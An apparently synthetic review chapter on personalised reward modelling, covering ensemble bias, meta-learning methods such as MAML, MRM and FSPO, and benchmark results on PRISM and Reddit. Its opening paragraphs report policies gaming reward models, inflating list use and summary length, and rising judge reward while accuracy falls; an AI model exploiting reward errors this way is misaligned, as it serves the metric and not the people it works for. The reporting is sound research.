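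In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited errors of this kind. In a dataset of helpful conversations, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on an ensemble's reward, the policy used lists in about half of its answers. Another policy, trained to summarise Reddit posts, doubled the length of its summaries. All the ensemble members gave higher rewards to these changes, even when their pretraining had differed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a policy towards unfamiliar responses, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A Bayesian final layer has a similar weakness, because it estimates uncertainty about the weights on the network's features but not about the features themselves.

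Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on the ensemble approaches the best possible reward as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n for n members. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the one that maximizes the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the judgements of several models at first got better at school mathematics problems, but with further training its accuracy fell while the judges' reward kept rising.

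Ensembles often provide much less independent information than their size suggests. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models provided only about as much as 1.5 independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a similar finding that nine of the most advanced language models, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes. Afrin and Shihab also compared several ways to combine five judges, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. None picked significantly better answers than the plain average, though the policy in this test solved only 3% of the problems, which made differences hard to detect.

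*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* proposes counting cases in which several models contradict themselves in the same way. This count gives a lower bound on shared error without needing correct answers, but it misses errors that the models make consistently. To find those, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks mathematical answers or new human judgements of the responses the policy now produces. Human judgements help only if the raters don't make the same mistake. If the ensemble learned to overrate long answers from raters who take length as a sign of effort, new judgements from the same raters would repeat the error.

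## Adapting to a new user from a few examples

A new user may supply only a handful of choices before expecting a system to suit them. Those choices are too few to learn their preferences, how reliable their feedback is and what they want today, so the system has to start from what it has learned about other people. Designers of recommender systems call this lack of data the cold-start problem. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses large language models to address it, and treats past data on the population and the user's own choices as separate sources of evidence about the user.

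### Population, user and session

Metz and colleagues propose three layers:

- A population model learns how irrational people usually are when they give each type of feedback. For example, it might learn that demonstrations are noisier than comparisons.
- A user model adjusts this to one person, such as someone who frowns when concentrating and not when displeased.
- A session or task model learns the reward for the current task. It can also account for the quality of feedback in this session, which may be worse if the person is tired.

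We can read this as a hierarchy of prior distributions, in which each layer supplies the starting assumption for the next. Let θ be any quantity the system has to estimate, such as the weight a person gives to brevity or the logarithm of their β for comparisons. Then

$$\theta_{\text{user}}\sim\mathcal N(\theta_{\text{population}},\,\tau^2),\qquad \theta_{\text{session}}\sim\mathcal N(\theta_{\text{user}},\,\omega^2)$$

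where τ² is how much people differ and ω² is how much one person varies between sessions. Suppose τ² is 4, ω² is 1, and the feedback from the current session gives an estimate with an error variance of 5. For a new user, the prior variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the system should give equal weight to the population average and to the session's feedback. For a user it has observed in many sessions, the prior variance is only 1. The user's own average then gets five sixths of the weight and the current session gets one sixth.

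The benefit of knowing the user depends on how large τ² is relative to ω². If τ² were 1 and ω² were 4, a long history with the user would reduce the prior variance only from 5 to 4, and the system would still have to learn most of what it needs in each session.

Metz and colleagues propose the layers but don't test them. Other researchers have built parts of the design. Raj's PEBS has population and user layers, but only for rating scales. VARS has user and session layers, but only for retrieving memories. Meta Reward Modeling, described below, has population and user layers for the reward, but uses the same feedback model for everyone. None of the three combines all the layers, or learns a person's reward together with the noise in several types of feedback.

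### Learning a starting point

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduces model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns initial parameters from which a model can adapt quickly. MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss.

For personalisation, each user counts as a separate learning task. The developer divides each training user's data into a support set, which the model adapts to, and a query set, which tests the result. The inner loop starts from shared parameters θ and adapts them to user i:

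$$\theta_i=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop then improves the starting point:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i)$$

Here L is the loss, and α and η are the step sizes. The outer loop changes θ but measures the loss at the adapted parameters θᵢ, so it has to calculate how changing the starting point θ would alter the inner step. This means taking the gradient of a gradient, which requires an extra pass through the network. An approximation that needs less compute leaves out this pass.

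Pooled training minimises the loss before any adaptation, which can produce a very different model. Suppose half of users prefer short answers by a reward gap of 2, and the other half prefer long ones by the same gap. A model represents the gap in favour of the short answer as wφ, where φ is a shared feature and w is the user's weight, which starts at 0. Before adaptation, the prediction is 50% whatever φ is, so learning a feature for length does not reduce the pooled loss. But if φ is 0, the gradient for w is also 0, and no amount of feedback from a user will change the prediction.

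MAML would learn the feature, because the feature lowers the loss after adaptation. With one comparison per user and an inner step size of 1, the best value of φ is about 1.63. If a new user picks the short answer once, the predicted chance that they pick it again rises from 50% to 79%, which matches how often members of the group choose the same way twice. The example may also explain why Barreto and colleagues gained nothing from refitting the final layer of a pooled reward model to each user.

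*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that MAML can be understood as inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. The starting point acts as the centre of the population's prior. Taking only a few short gradient steps keeps each user's model near that centre, much as a narrow prior would.

### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, applies MAML to personalised reward models. As with reward features, each user's reward is a weighted sum of functions that everyone shares. The main experiments use two of these base functions, which take embeddings from an existing reward model as input. MRM also learns w₀, the weights from which every user starts. Training repeats these steps:

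1. Pick a small batch of users and give each of them the starting weights w₀.
2. Take one gradient step on each user's support set, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Only the user's weights change.
3. Calculate each user's loss on their query set. In the experiments, this held 90% of the user's training comparisons, and the support set held 10%.
4. Give more influence to the users with the highest losses.
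5. Update w₀ and the base functions to reduce the reweighted losses.

For a new user, the system carries out only the second step and stores the resulting weights.

If d is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, the inner step for a single comparison is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\big[1-\sigma(w\cdot d)\big]\,d$$

Suppose the starting weights are (1, 0), d is (−1, 2) and α is 0.5. The reward gap is −1, so the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.27. The step adds 0.5 × 0.73 × (−1, 2) to the weights, which become about (0.63, 0.73). The gap is now 0.83, and the model gives the same choice a probability of 0.70.

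A single comparison was enough to reverse the model's ranking of the two responses. This is desirable if the user meant their choice, but not if they misread a response. MRM has no separate noise parameter, so it treats every user's choices as equally reliable. If the loss used a β of 0.5, the same comparison would move the weights only to (0.84, 0.31), and the model would still rank the rejected response higher. A population model of the noise in each type of feedback, as Metz and colleagues propose, could therefore help set how far one piece of feedback should move the weights.

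### Users who are hard to fit

Averaging the loss over users can produce a starting point that suits the majority and leaves unusual people poorly served. To counter this, MRM multiplies each user's query loss L by

$$\sigma\left(\frac{L_i-c}{s}\right)$$

where c is a threshold based on the losses in the batch and s controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, the threshold separates the harder half of users from the easier half and s is 0.5. If c is 0.7, a user with a loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.35 and one with a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.65.

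A high loss doesn't show why a user is hard to fit. Someone who answers at random has an expected loss of at least 0.69 per comparison under any model, so they may get more weight than a consistent person with fairly unusual tastes. The users Cai and colleagues want to emphasise include people with inconsistent feedback, but the training can't make their answers predictable.

To find out which parts of MRM mattered, the researchers removed one at a time. The table gives accuracy on new users in PRISM, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users:

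| Version | All new users | Worst-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| No meta-learning, weights fitted separately for each user | 63.1% | 36.1% |
| No extra weight on hard-to-fit users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One adaptable network in place of the base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |

Meta-learning added the most, at 1.8 percentage points, but more than half of this gain only made up for accuracy lost by fitting weights to very little data, since a pooled Bradley–Terry model scored 64.2%. The extra weight on hard-to-fit users added 0.4 points overall and 0.7 for the worst-scoring tenth, about as much as the results varied between random divisions. A threshold that singled out the hardest 10% of users gave lower accuracy than one set at 50%, even for the worst-scoring users.

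An accuracy of 37.9% is below chance, but this doesn't mean that MRM gets these people's preferences backwards. The PRISM participants had about six conversations each, so some would score badly through bad luck alone. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the worst-scoring tenth would average about 37%. To learn whether the model fails particular people, a developer would need to identify them with one set of comparisons and measure their accuracy with another.

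Cai and colleagues' tests with different numbers of base functions also suggest that MRM learns little about individual taste from this kind of data. With one base function, a user's weight can strengthen or weaken the shared reward, but it can't change which response scores higher unless it is negative. Adding a second function, which lets users rank responses differently, improved accuracy only slightly, and using more than two brought no noticeable gain.

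They didn't train any policies on these rewards, and they assumed that each user's preferences stay the same.

### An earlier use in robotics

Meta-learning a reward model reduced the feedback needed by much more in robotics, where the new "user" was a new task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used MAML to pretrain a reward model on artificial comparisons from ten simulated manipulation tasks, then tested it on six others, including closing a window and opening a drawer. PEBBLE, an earlier method that learned each task from scratch, had needed 25,000 comparisons for the drawer. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's feedback, policies trained with the pretrained model solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE couldn't learn a useful policy from that amount.

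Each time new comparisons arrived, the system restarted from its pretrained weights and adapted to all the feedback so far. Continuing from the latest weights generally gave worse results. Restarting matters because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns, so early comparisons may cover a narrow and unrepresentative set of movements.

People also trained simulated robots with this method. The system chose pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, but the two clips in a pair often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and included more randomly chosen pairs. In the manipulation tasks, the pretrained system's robot soon began to touch and move objects, which is probably why people found its questions easier to answer than PEBBLE's. Pretraining can thus improve the feedback as well as reduce how much is needed.

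The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. The hand stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 11 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When the robot pushed a block, the block ended 6 cm from one target and 19 cm from another, compared with 17 cm and 28 cm for PEBBLE.

### Training on synthetic users

MAML adapts through gradient steps, but a network can also learn its own way of adapting. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a few of a user's past choices into a language model's prompt and trains the model to predict another choice by the same person. Researchers call this approach black-box meta-learning because nobody specifies how the network should use the examples. Eight choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user.

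FSPO trains the policy directly, as DPO does. In an extended version, the model first describes the user based on their choices, then uses that description to write a response.

Singh and colleagues couldn't find a large enough set of suitable preferences from real people, so they used language models to generate more than a million. The data had to be diverse, so that new users would resemble someone in the training data. It also had to be consistent, or the model would have nothing to learn about each user.

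To make the answers more diverse, a language model listed several viewpoints on each question and then wrote an answer from each viewpoint. If the question was how to learn to cook, for example, one answer might recommend videos and another a cooking class. This method, combined with using several models to write the answers, reduced the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71.

To make each invented user's preferences consistent, the researchers added details to the user's description until it settled most choices. If a description didn't mention diet, for example, the labelling model might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and steakhouses in another. When the description didn't settle a choice, the system picked one response at random and added a detail that would justify it. The entropy of the labels fell from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13.

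The largest test had 1,500 synthetic users who asked everyday questions. A language model that read each user's full description judged whether they would prefer the new response to one from the original Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
| Preference training without personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
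| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people. Each person made nine comparisons for the model to learn from, then judged responses to 11 other questions. They preferred FSPO's response to the original model's 68.2% of the time. FSPO won 72.3% of the time against a model trained to imitate responses from the training data.

These results show that people liked FSPO's answers, but not that personalisation was the reason. Preference training without personalisation already beat the original model 72.4% of the time with synthetic users, and the human study didn't include a model trained that way. A stronger test would give each person one response based on their own choices and one based on somebody else's.

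An appendix reports that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences on PRISM, while preference training without personalisation predicted 61.7%. FSPO's 82.8% is also far above MRM's 64.9%. The appendix doesn't state how many examples each user supplied or how the researchers divided the data, so it is hard to know what accounts for the difference.

### Adaptation without changing any weights

FSPO doesn't update its weights for a new user, who only needs to supply examples for the prompt. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, had earlier used a similar method, GPO, with a separate and much smaller network. GPO reads a list of pairs (x, y), where x is the embedding of a question and an answer and y is how strongly a group favours that answer. It then predicts y for new questions. Training maximises

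$$\mathbb E_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p\big(y_i^g\mid x_{1:n},\,y_{1:m}^g\big)\right]$$

where g is a training group, n is the number of pairs and m is the number that the network receives as examples. Because m varies at random, the network learns to work with different amounts of data.

GPO adapts a standard transformer to this task in two ways. It doesn't encode the examples' positions, so their order makes no difference. It also lets each prediction draw on the examples but not on the other questions that need predictions.

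Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on survey answers from 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. Given 15 or 20 answered questions from a new group, GPO predicted the group's other answers with an alignment score 7.1% higher than the next best method's for the American groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. The score measures how similar the predicted and actual distributions of answers are. The next best method usually involved fine-tuning a whole language model across groups, which took about 4.7 times as long as GPO. Adding the example answers to an ordinary language model's prompt made its predictions worse, at least with the two 2023 models in the study.

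GPO also did best at predicting individuals' answers, which vary within any demographic group. The researchers took 100 people from each of 15 surveys and used 12 of each person's answers to predict another 18. All of these questions were multiple choice, so the tests don't show how well GPO handles long responses.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer model of this kind that also estimates its own confidence. It takes example preferences and outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the user will prefer one response to another. The distribution has a mean μ and an amount of evidence κ. When μ is 0.7, increasing κ from 10 to 100 reduces the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.05. A system could use the standard deviation to decide whether a new user has supplied enough examples.

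### Do choices contain enough information?

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that adapting to unfamiliar users from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even with an expressive transformer and unlimited data. Their theorem is much narrower than this claim.

It concerns a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in language models. The user's reward is θ · d, where d is the difference in known features between two responses. The model averages the choices it has observed and predicts a new one for features d* as follows:

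$$\hat\mu=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j,\qquad \hat P=\sigma\big(\hat\mu^\top U d_*\big)$$

Here M is the number of examples, and z is +1 or −1 depending on which response the user picked. Training sets one matrix U for all users. As M grows, μ̂ approaches a nonlinear function of θ, so no single matrix can recover θ from it for every user.

We can see this with one feature and a difference of 1. The average of z then approaches tanh(θ/2). Suppose U is exactly right for a user with θ = 1:

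| True θ | Average of z | Model's estimate of θ | True chance of preferred response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.65 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.964 | 2.09 | 98% | 89% |

The average of z still determines θ completely. Someone with θ = 4 picks the preferred response 98.2% of the time, and the log of the odds, log(0.982/0.018), is 4. The model gets the wrong answer because it can only multiply the average by a constant.

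The same holds with many features if they are known and the differences between responses vary in every direction (the full-rank condition that Sun and colleagues assume elsewhere). Only one θ can then produce a user's choice probabilities, so ordinary logistic regression finds it with enough data. The theorem shows a limit of one simple architecture, not of binary choices. In the example, the model ranks the two responses correctly for every user, so its errors would not reduce pairwise accuracy.

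### What response times add

Sun and colleagues propose adding response times. In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the reward gap, so a linear readout is enough. They tested this on synthetic users, some of whom came from a different distribution than the training users:

| Model and input | Familiar kind of user | Unfamiliar kind of user |
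|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy for unfamiliar users but slightly reduced it for familiar ones. The theorem doesn't cover GPT-2, which has many nonlinear layers. GPT-2 may therefore have done poorly without response times only because it hadn't learned to adapt to users unlike those in training. Logistic regression on each new user's choices would have tested whether the choices lacked the necessary information, but the experiments don't include it.

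The method's guarantee is also of limited use for a single new user, because it assumes that K people with identical rewards answer every question. The bound on the error includes a term of 1/K, so with one person it doesn't shrink to zero, however many questions they answer. With many such people, the choices alone would reveal the size of each gap, because the share who pick a response could fall between 0 and 1.

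The real data came from 42 people who made 60 to 200 choices each. Each option contained two foods, and the person would receive one of them at random. The features were the person's own ratings of the foods. With 16 example choices, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on people held out as a new type from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, they raised it from 58.1% to 60.5%. Choosing between snacks involves little reading, so the times are easier to interpret than those for long chatbot responses.

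### When the starting point misleads

A starting point learned from other people helps typical users and can harm unusual ones. Suppose people's weights on brevity have a standard deviation of 1 around the population average, and a user's few choices give an estimate with an error variance of 1. The best compromise for the population is halfway between the average and the user's own estimate. For a user whose true weight is δ away from the average, the expected squared error is then (δ² + 1)/4:

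| Distance from the average, δ | Error with the population prior | Error with the user's choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 1.00 |

The prior makes estimates worse on average for anyone more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, or about 8% of people if the weights are normally distributed. The share could be much larger if a developer trains the model in one country and releases it in another. More feedback limits the harm. With nine times as much, the error for a user 4 standard deviations from the mean falls to 0.25, which is still higher than the 0.11 from using the user's choices alone.

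Hejna and Sadigh likewise expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one when the new task is very different from earlier tasks. Their door-closing experiment shows a mild version of the problem. The robot could close the door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first. PEBBLE, which had no pretrained reward, made real progress on this task, although it had failed completely at closing a window.

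Training on synthetic users adds another risk, because they may differ from real people in ways that affect the model's starting point for adaptation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares real survey respondents with synthetic ones built from their descriptions. The synthetic answers closely reproduced what a description explains about people in general, but only weakly matched those of the individuals described. They were also highly predictable and varied in fewer ways. A model that learns to adapt to such users may learn to infer a stereotype from a few choices and miss how a real person differs from it.

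Singh and colleagues tried to avoid stereotypes by settling undecided preferences at random, which can give a synthetic user any combination of tastes. But their synthetic users are unrealistically consistent. If the remaining entropy of 0.13 nats is spread evenly over the comparisons, a synthetic user would make the same choice twice about 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the people in the three-day repeat test. A model trained on these users may therefore infer too much from a single choice.

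Synthetic text can mislead a model even without personalisation. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), predictors trained on synthetic answers ranked other synthetic answers accurately, with a correlation of 0.947. On real answers from an online platform, their predictions had a correlation of only −0.073 with users' engagement. Predictors trained on real answers transferred much better to synthetic ones, with a correlation of 0.759. Engagement isn't the same as preference, and the test concerned real and synthetic answers rather than different users. Still, it shows that a model can be accurate on generated data and fail to predict how people respond.

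Singh and colleagues suggest training the model on synthetic preferences when a developer has little or no real data, then fine-tuning it on real preferences as they arrive. The developer could hold back some real preferences to check whether the initial model predicts new users' choices better than a pooled model does.

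## How well these models predict real people's preferences

Most tests of personalised reward models on real people's preferences use either PRISM or Reddit TLDR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Both datasets record who made each judgement.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person to have two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. Researchers turn the scores into comparisons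 by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one.

Some features of PRISM make individual taste hard to detect. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers within 50 words, which removes most differences in length, a common cause of disagreement in other datasets. After the first turn, both answers come from the same model, so the answers and their scores are more alike. Participants also wrote their own messages, so different people rarely judged the same answers, and we can't directly measure how often they would have disagreed. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a slider takes more thought than choosing between two answers and adds some noise.

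Reddit TLDR has fewer people but much more data from each. Cai and colleagues kept the 40 raters with at least 50 judgements, who averaged about 3,750 each. However, the project gave raters a rubric and screened them, which left less room for individual taste.

To test a reward model, Cai and colleagues randomly assign half of the people to be seen users and half to be new users, and divide each person's judgements into a training half and a test half. The model trains on the seen users' training data, then adapts to each new user with that user's training data. In PRISM, each new user's training data is about three conversations. For Reddit, the researchers limit the training data to 50 comparisons per new user and use 100 or 150 from each seen user. They repeat the process with 20 random divisions of the users.

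### The methods side by side

The table gives the average pairwise accuracy per user. The last two columns differ in how many comparisons each seen user supplied:

| Method | PRISM, seen users | PRISM, new users | Reddit, new users (100) | Reddit, new users (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
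| GPO | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older base | 64.8% | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Across all PRISM users, the Bradley–Terry model, which uses no information about the user, scored 64.4%. Among earlier personalised methods, SynthesizeMe matched this score and the others scored lower. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) scored 65.3%.

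Part of this small gain comes from a newer reward model rather than from personalisation. Most of the other methods used embeddings from the first version of Skywork-Reward, an openly available reward model, while the 65.3% result used the second. With the first version, MRM scored 64.9%, so the like-for-like gain is 0.5 points. The paper marks only the results with the newer version as statistically significant, and it doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained on that version. Ordinary pooled training on PRISM raised the original Skywork model's accuracy from 59.5% to 64.4%, about ten times the 0.5-point gain.

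Other researchers have found similar accuracy for pooled models. Raj's pooled model predicted 64.0% of choices by PRISM participants it had not trained on. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.5% for a pooled model and between 49% and 63% for the personalised methods it tested.

LoRe's original paper reported a surprising ten-point gain on PRISM, but Rezk and colleagues report that its published code doesn't reproduce this result because of a problem in how LoRe's developers prepared the data. They also found that PReF, another personalised method, used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o mini had simulated the users' choices. A high published score on "PRISM" may therefore be weak evidence that a method predicts real participants' preferences.

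Personalisation helped somewhat more on Reddit. With the older base, MRM beat Bradley–Terry by 1.2 to 1.3 points for new users, and LoRe beat it by 0.6 to 0.8. But each test had only 20 new users, and scores typically varied by about a point between random splits.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method for new users with little feedback. Raj found that this method predicted PRISM ratings with less error than PEBS did. We can't infer from that result how the method would rank in the table, because PEBS itself reduces rating errors without changing pairwise accuracy.

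### Why the gains are small

One possible reason is that each person supplies too few examples. Cai and colleagues found that every method they tested improved as new users supplied more examples, and the larger gains on Reddit also fit this explanation. Still, 50 comparisons per person led to a gain of only about one point.

Another possibility is that people mostly agree. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in 90% of comparisons and people are evenly split on the other 10%. If each person picks the response they prefer 88.1% of the time, a perfect pooled model scores 84.3% and a perfect personalised one 88.1%. Personalisation can then add at most 3.8 points, however much data each user supplies.

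The third possibility is noise, which limits the accuracy of any model. If someone picks a given response with probability p, they give the same answer on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If R is the average rate at which people repeat their answers, then

$$R\;\le\;\text{best possible accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

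The upper limit applies if every comparison is equally noisy, and the lower limit applies if people are completely certain about some comparisons and choose at random on the rest.

We can apply this to the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people were more consistent about strong preferences:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Best possible accuracy |
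|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 58.6% | 58.6–70.7% |
| "Much better" | 73.9% | 73.9–84.6% |
| Both | 68.0% | 68.0–80.0% |

These limits are rough because they come from 75 comparisons by ten people, but they suggest that some reward models are already close to the limit. The same study trained a reward model on 291 strong preferences, using people's own ChatGPT questions and personal memories. The model predicted 72.8% of choices by people who weren't in its training data, even though it weighted 12 features of the responses the same way for everyone.

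Noise probably doesn't explain all of the errors on PRISM. In the tests of PLUS, GPT-4.1 predicted about 74% of new participants' choices without any information about the participants. Those tests may have used easier comparisons, but the result suggests that small reward models also miss differences in quality that most people would notice.

Repeated judgements could show which explanation is right. A developer would need to ask some raters the same question twice and also ask several raters the same question. The limits above then apply to a pooled model too, if R is the rate at which two different raters agree. Suppose a personalised reward model scores 65% in each of these cases:

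| Same rater gives the same answer | Two raters give the same answer | Best personalised accuracy | Best pooled accuracy | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 90–95% | 88–94% | The model judges quality poorly, and people differ too little for personalisation to help much |
| 90% | 55% | 90–95% | 55–66% | The model has learned too little about each user |
| 56% | 55% | 56–67% | 55–66% | The answers are mostly noise |

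Researchers can't distinguish these cases with PRISM because it has no planned repeats and little overlap in what different people judged. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that preference datasets include such checks, along with reworded questions and randomly ordered responses. Without random ordering, someone who always picks the response on the left would seem perfectly consistent.

### A test based on personal criteria

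A benchmark can avoid noisy choices by defining in advance what each user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. Each question came from an existing dataset, along with a list of what the user who asked it wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another designed to avoid them.

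Five annotators then scored the answers from 1 to 5. Answers written to meet the user's criteria averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on those criteria, and the rejected answers averaged about 1.5. According to the paper, the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but the rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The annotators checked the answers against the listed criteria, so we don't know which answer the users would have chosen.

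Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, and scored 75.5% on society and 72.4% on arts. It had written the answers itself, which may have given it an advantage. The other models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do better.

These models scored well above 50% even though none of them received any information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria often overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people with a problem at work would find useful. The small differences in general quality probably also helped. Writing style also gave some information, since a simple classifier that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61–65% of the time.

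When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This shows that the answers match the criteria, which is unsurprising because the same model used those criteria to write the answers. It doesn't show that real people's choices are this predictable.

In practice, a system has to infer the criteria from a user's history. Ma and colleagues gave general reward models a profile containing ten of the user's relevant past questions, and the models' accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn the profile into a list of likely criteria. When the reward models received this list instead of the profile, they regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no profile.

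Fine-tuning reward models to use profiles had mixed results. Profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller base model was often more accurate to begin with.

Real users don't always want a system to use what it knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when a language model could use memories about the user where relevant, users preferred its answer 38.7% of the time and an answer without memories 41.9% of the time. When its instructions encouraged it to use memories wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges chose the answers with memories substantially more often than users did.

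In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised responses correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, and stronger language-model judges such as GPT-5.4 did about as well. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately with one another about how good the personalisation was, so other people's ratings can't fully replace the user's own either.

### Accuracy and the resulting policy

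A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Suppose a system generates ten responses and uses the one with the highest reward. One reward model scores the worst response highest but ranks the other nine perfectly. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%, but the system always uses the worst response. Another model scores the best response highest and ranks the rest at random. Its expected accuracy is only 60%, but the system always uses the best response.

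*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of ordinary reward models and the performance of policies trained with them. Models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy also lead to answers that better meet users' personal criteria. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train policies with PPO. A language model then judged the resulting answers against each user's criteria. The reward models' ranking by benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in the best-of-16 test and 0.37 with their ranking in the PPO test, where 1 means an identical order.

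Six models are too few to support the paper's claim that benchmark accuracy faithfully predicts policy performance. With that few, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best results in both tests. But the benchmark identified the best of the six, and its correlations were higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks. The PPO training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may be why two of the six policies performed worse than the untrained one.

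Rezk and colleagues studied a cheaper way to personalise a policy. Training a separate policy for every user is expensive, so they used reward-guided decoding, which lets one language model serve everyone. Each time the model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word), the system considers the most likely candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(\text{token}\mid\text{text so far})+\lambda\,r(\text{text so far}+\text{token},\ \text{user})$$

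where π is the language model's probability and λ sets how much the reward counts. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished text, although most of the reward models had learned from complete responses.

They then measured policy accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which this combined score is higher for the response the user preferred. On a version of the Reddit data with simple preferences about style, the Kendall rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, so a given pair of methods ranked in the same order on both measures only about 54–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29. These estimates are imprecise because the Reddit comparison covered only eight methods and the PRISM one used a single test comparison for each of 139 users.

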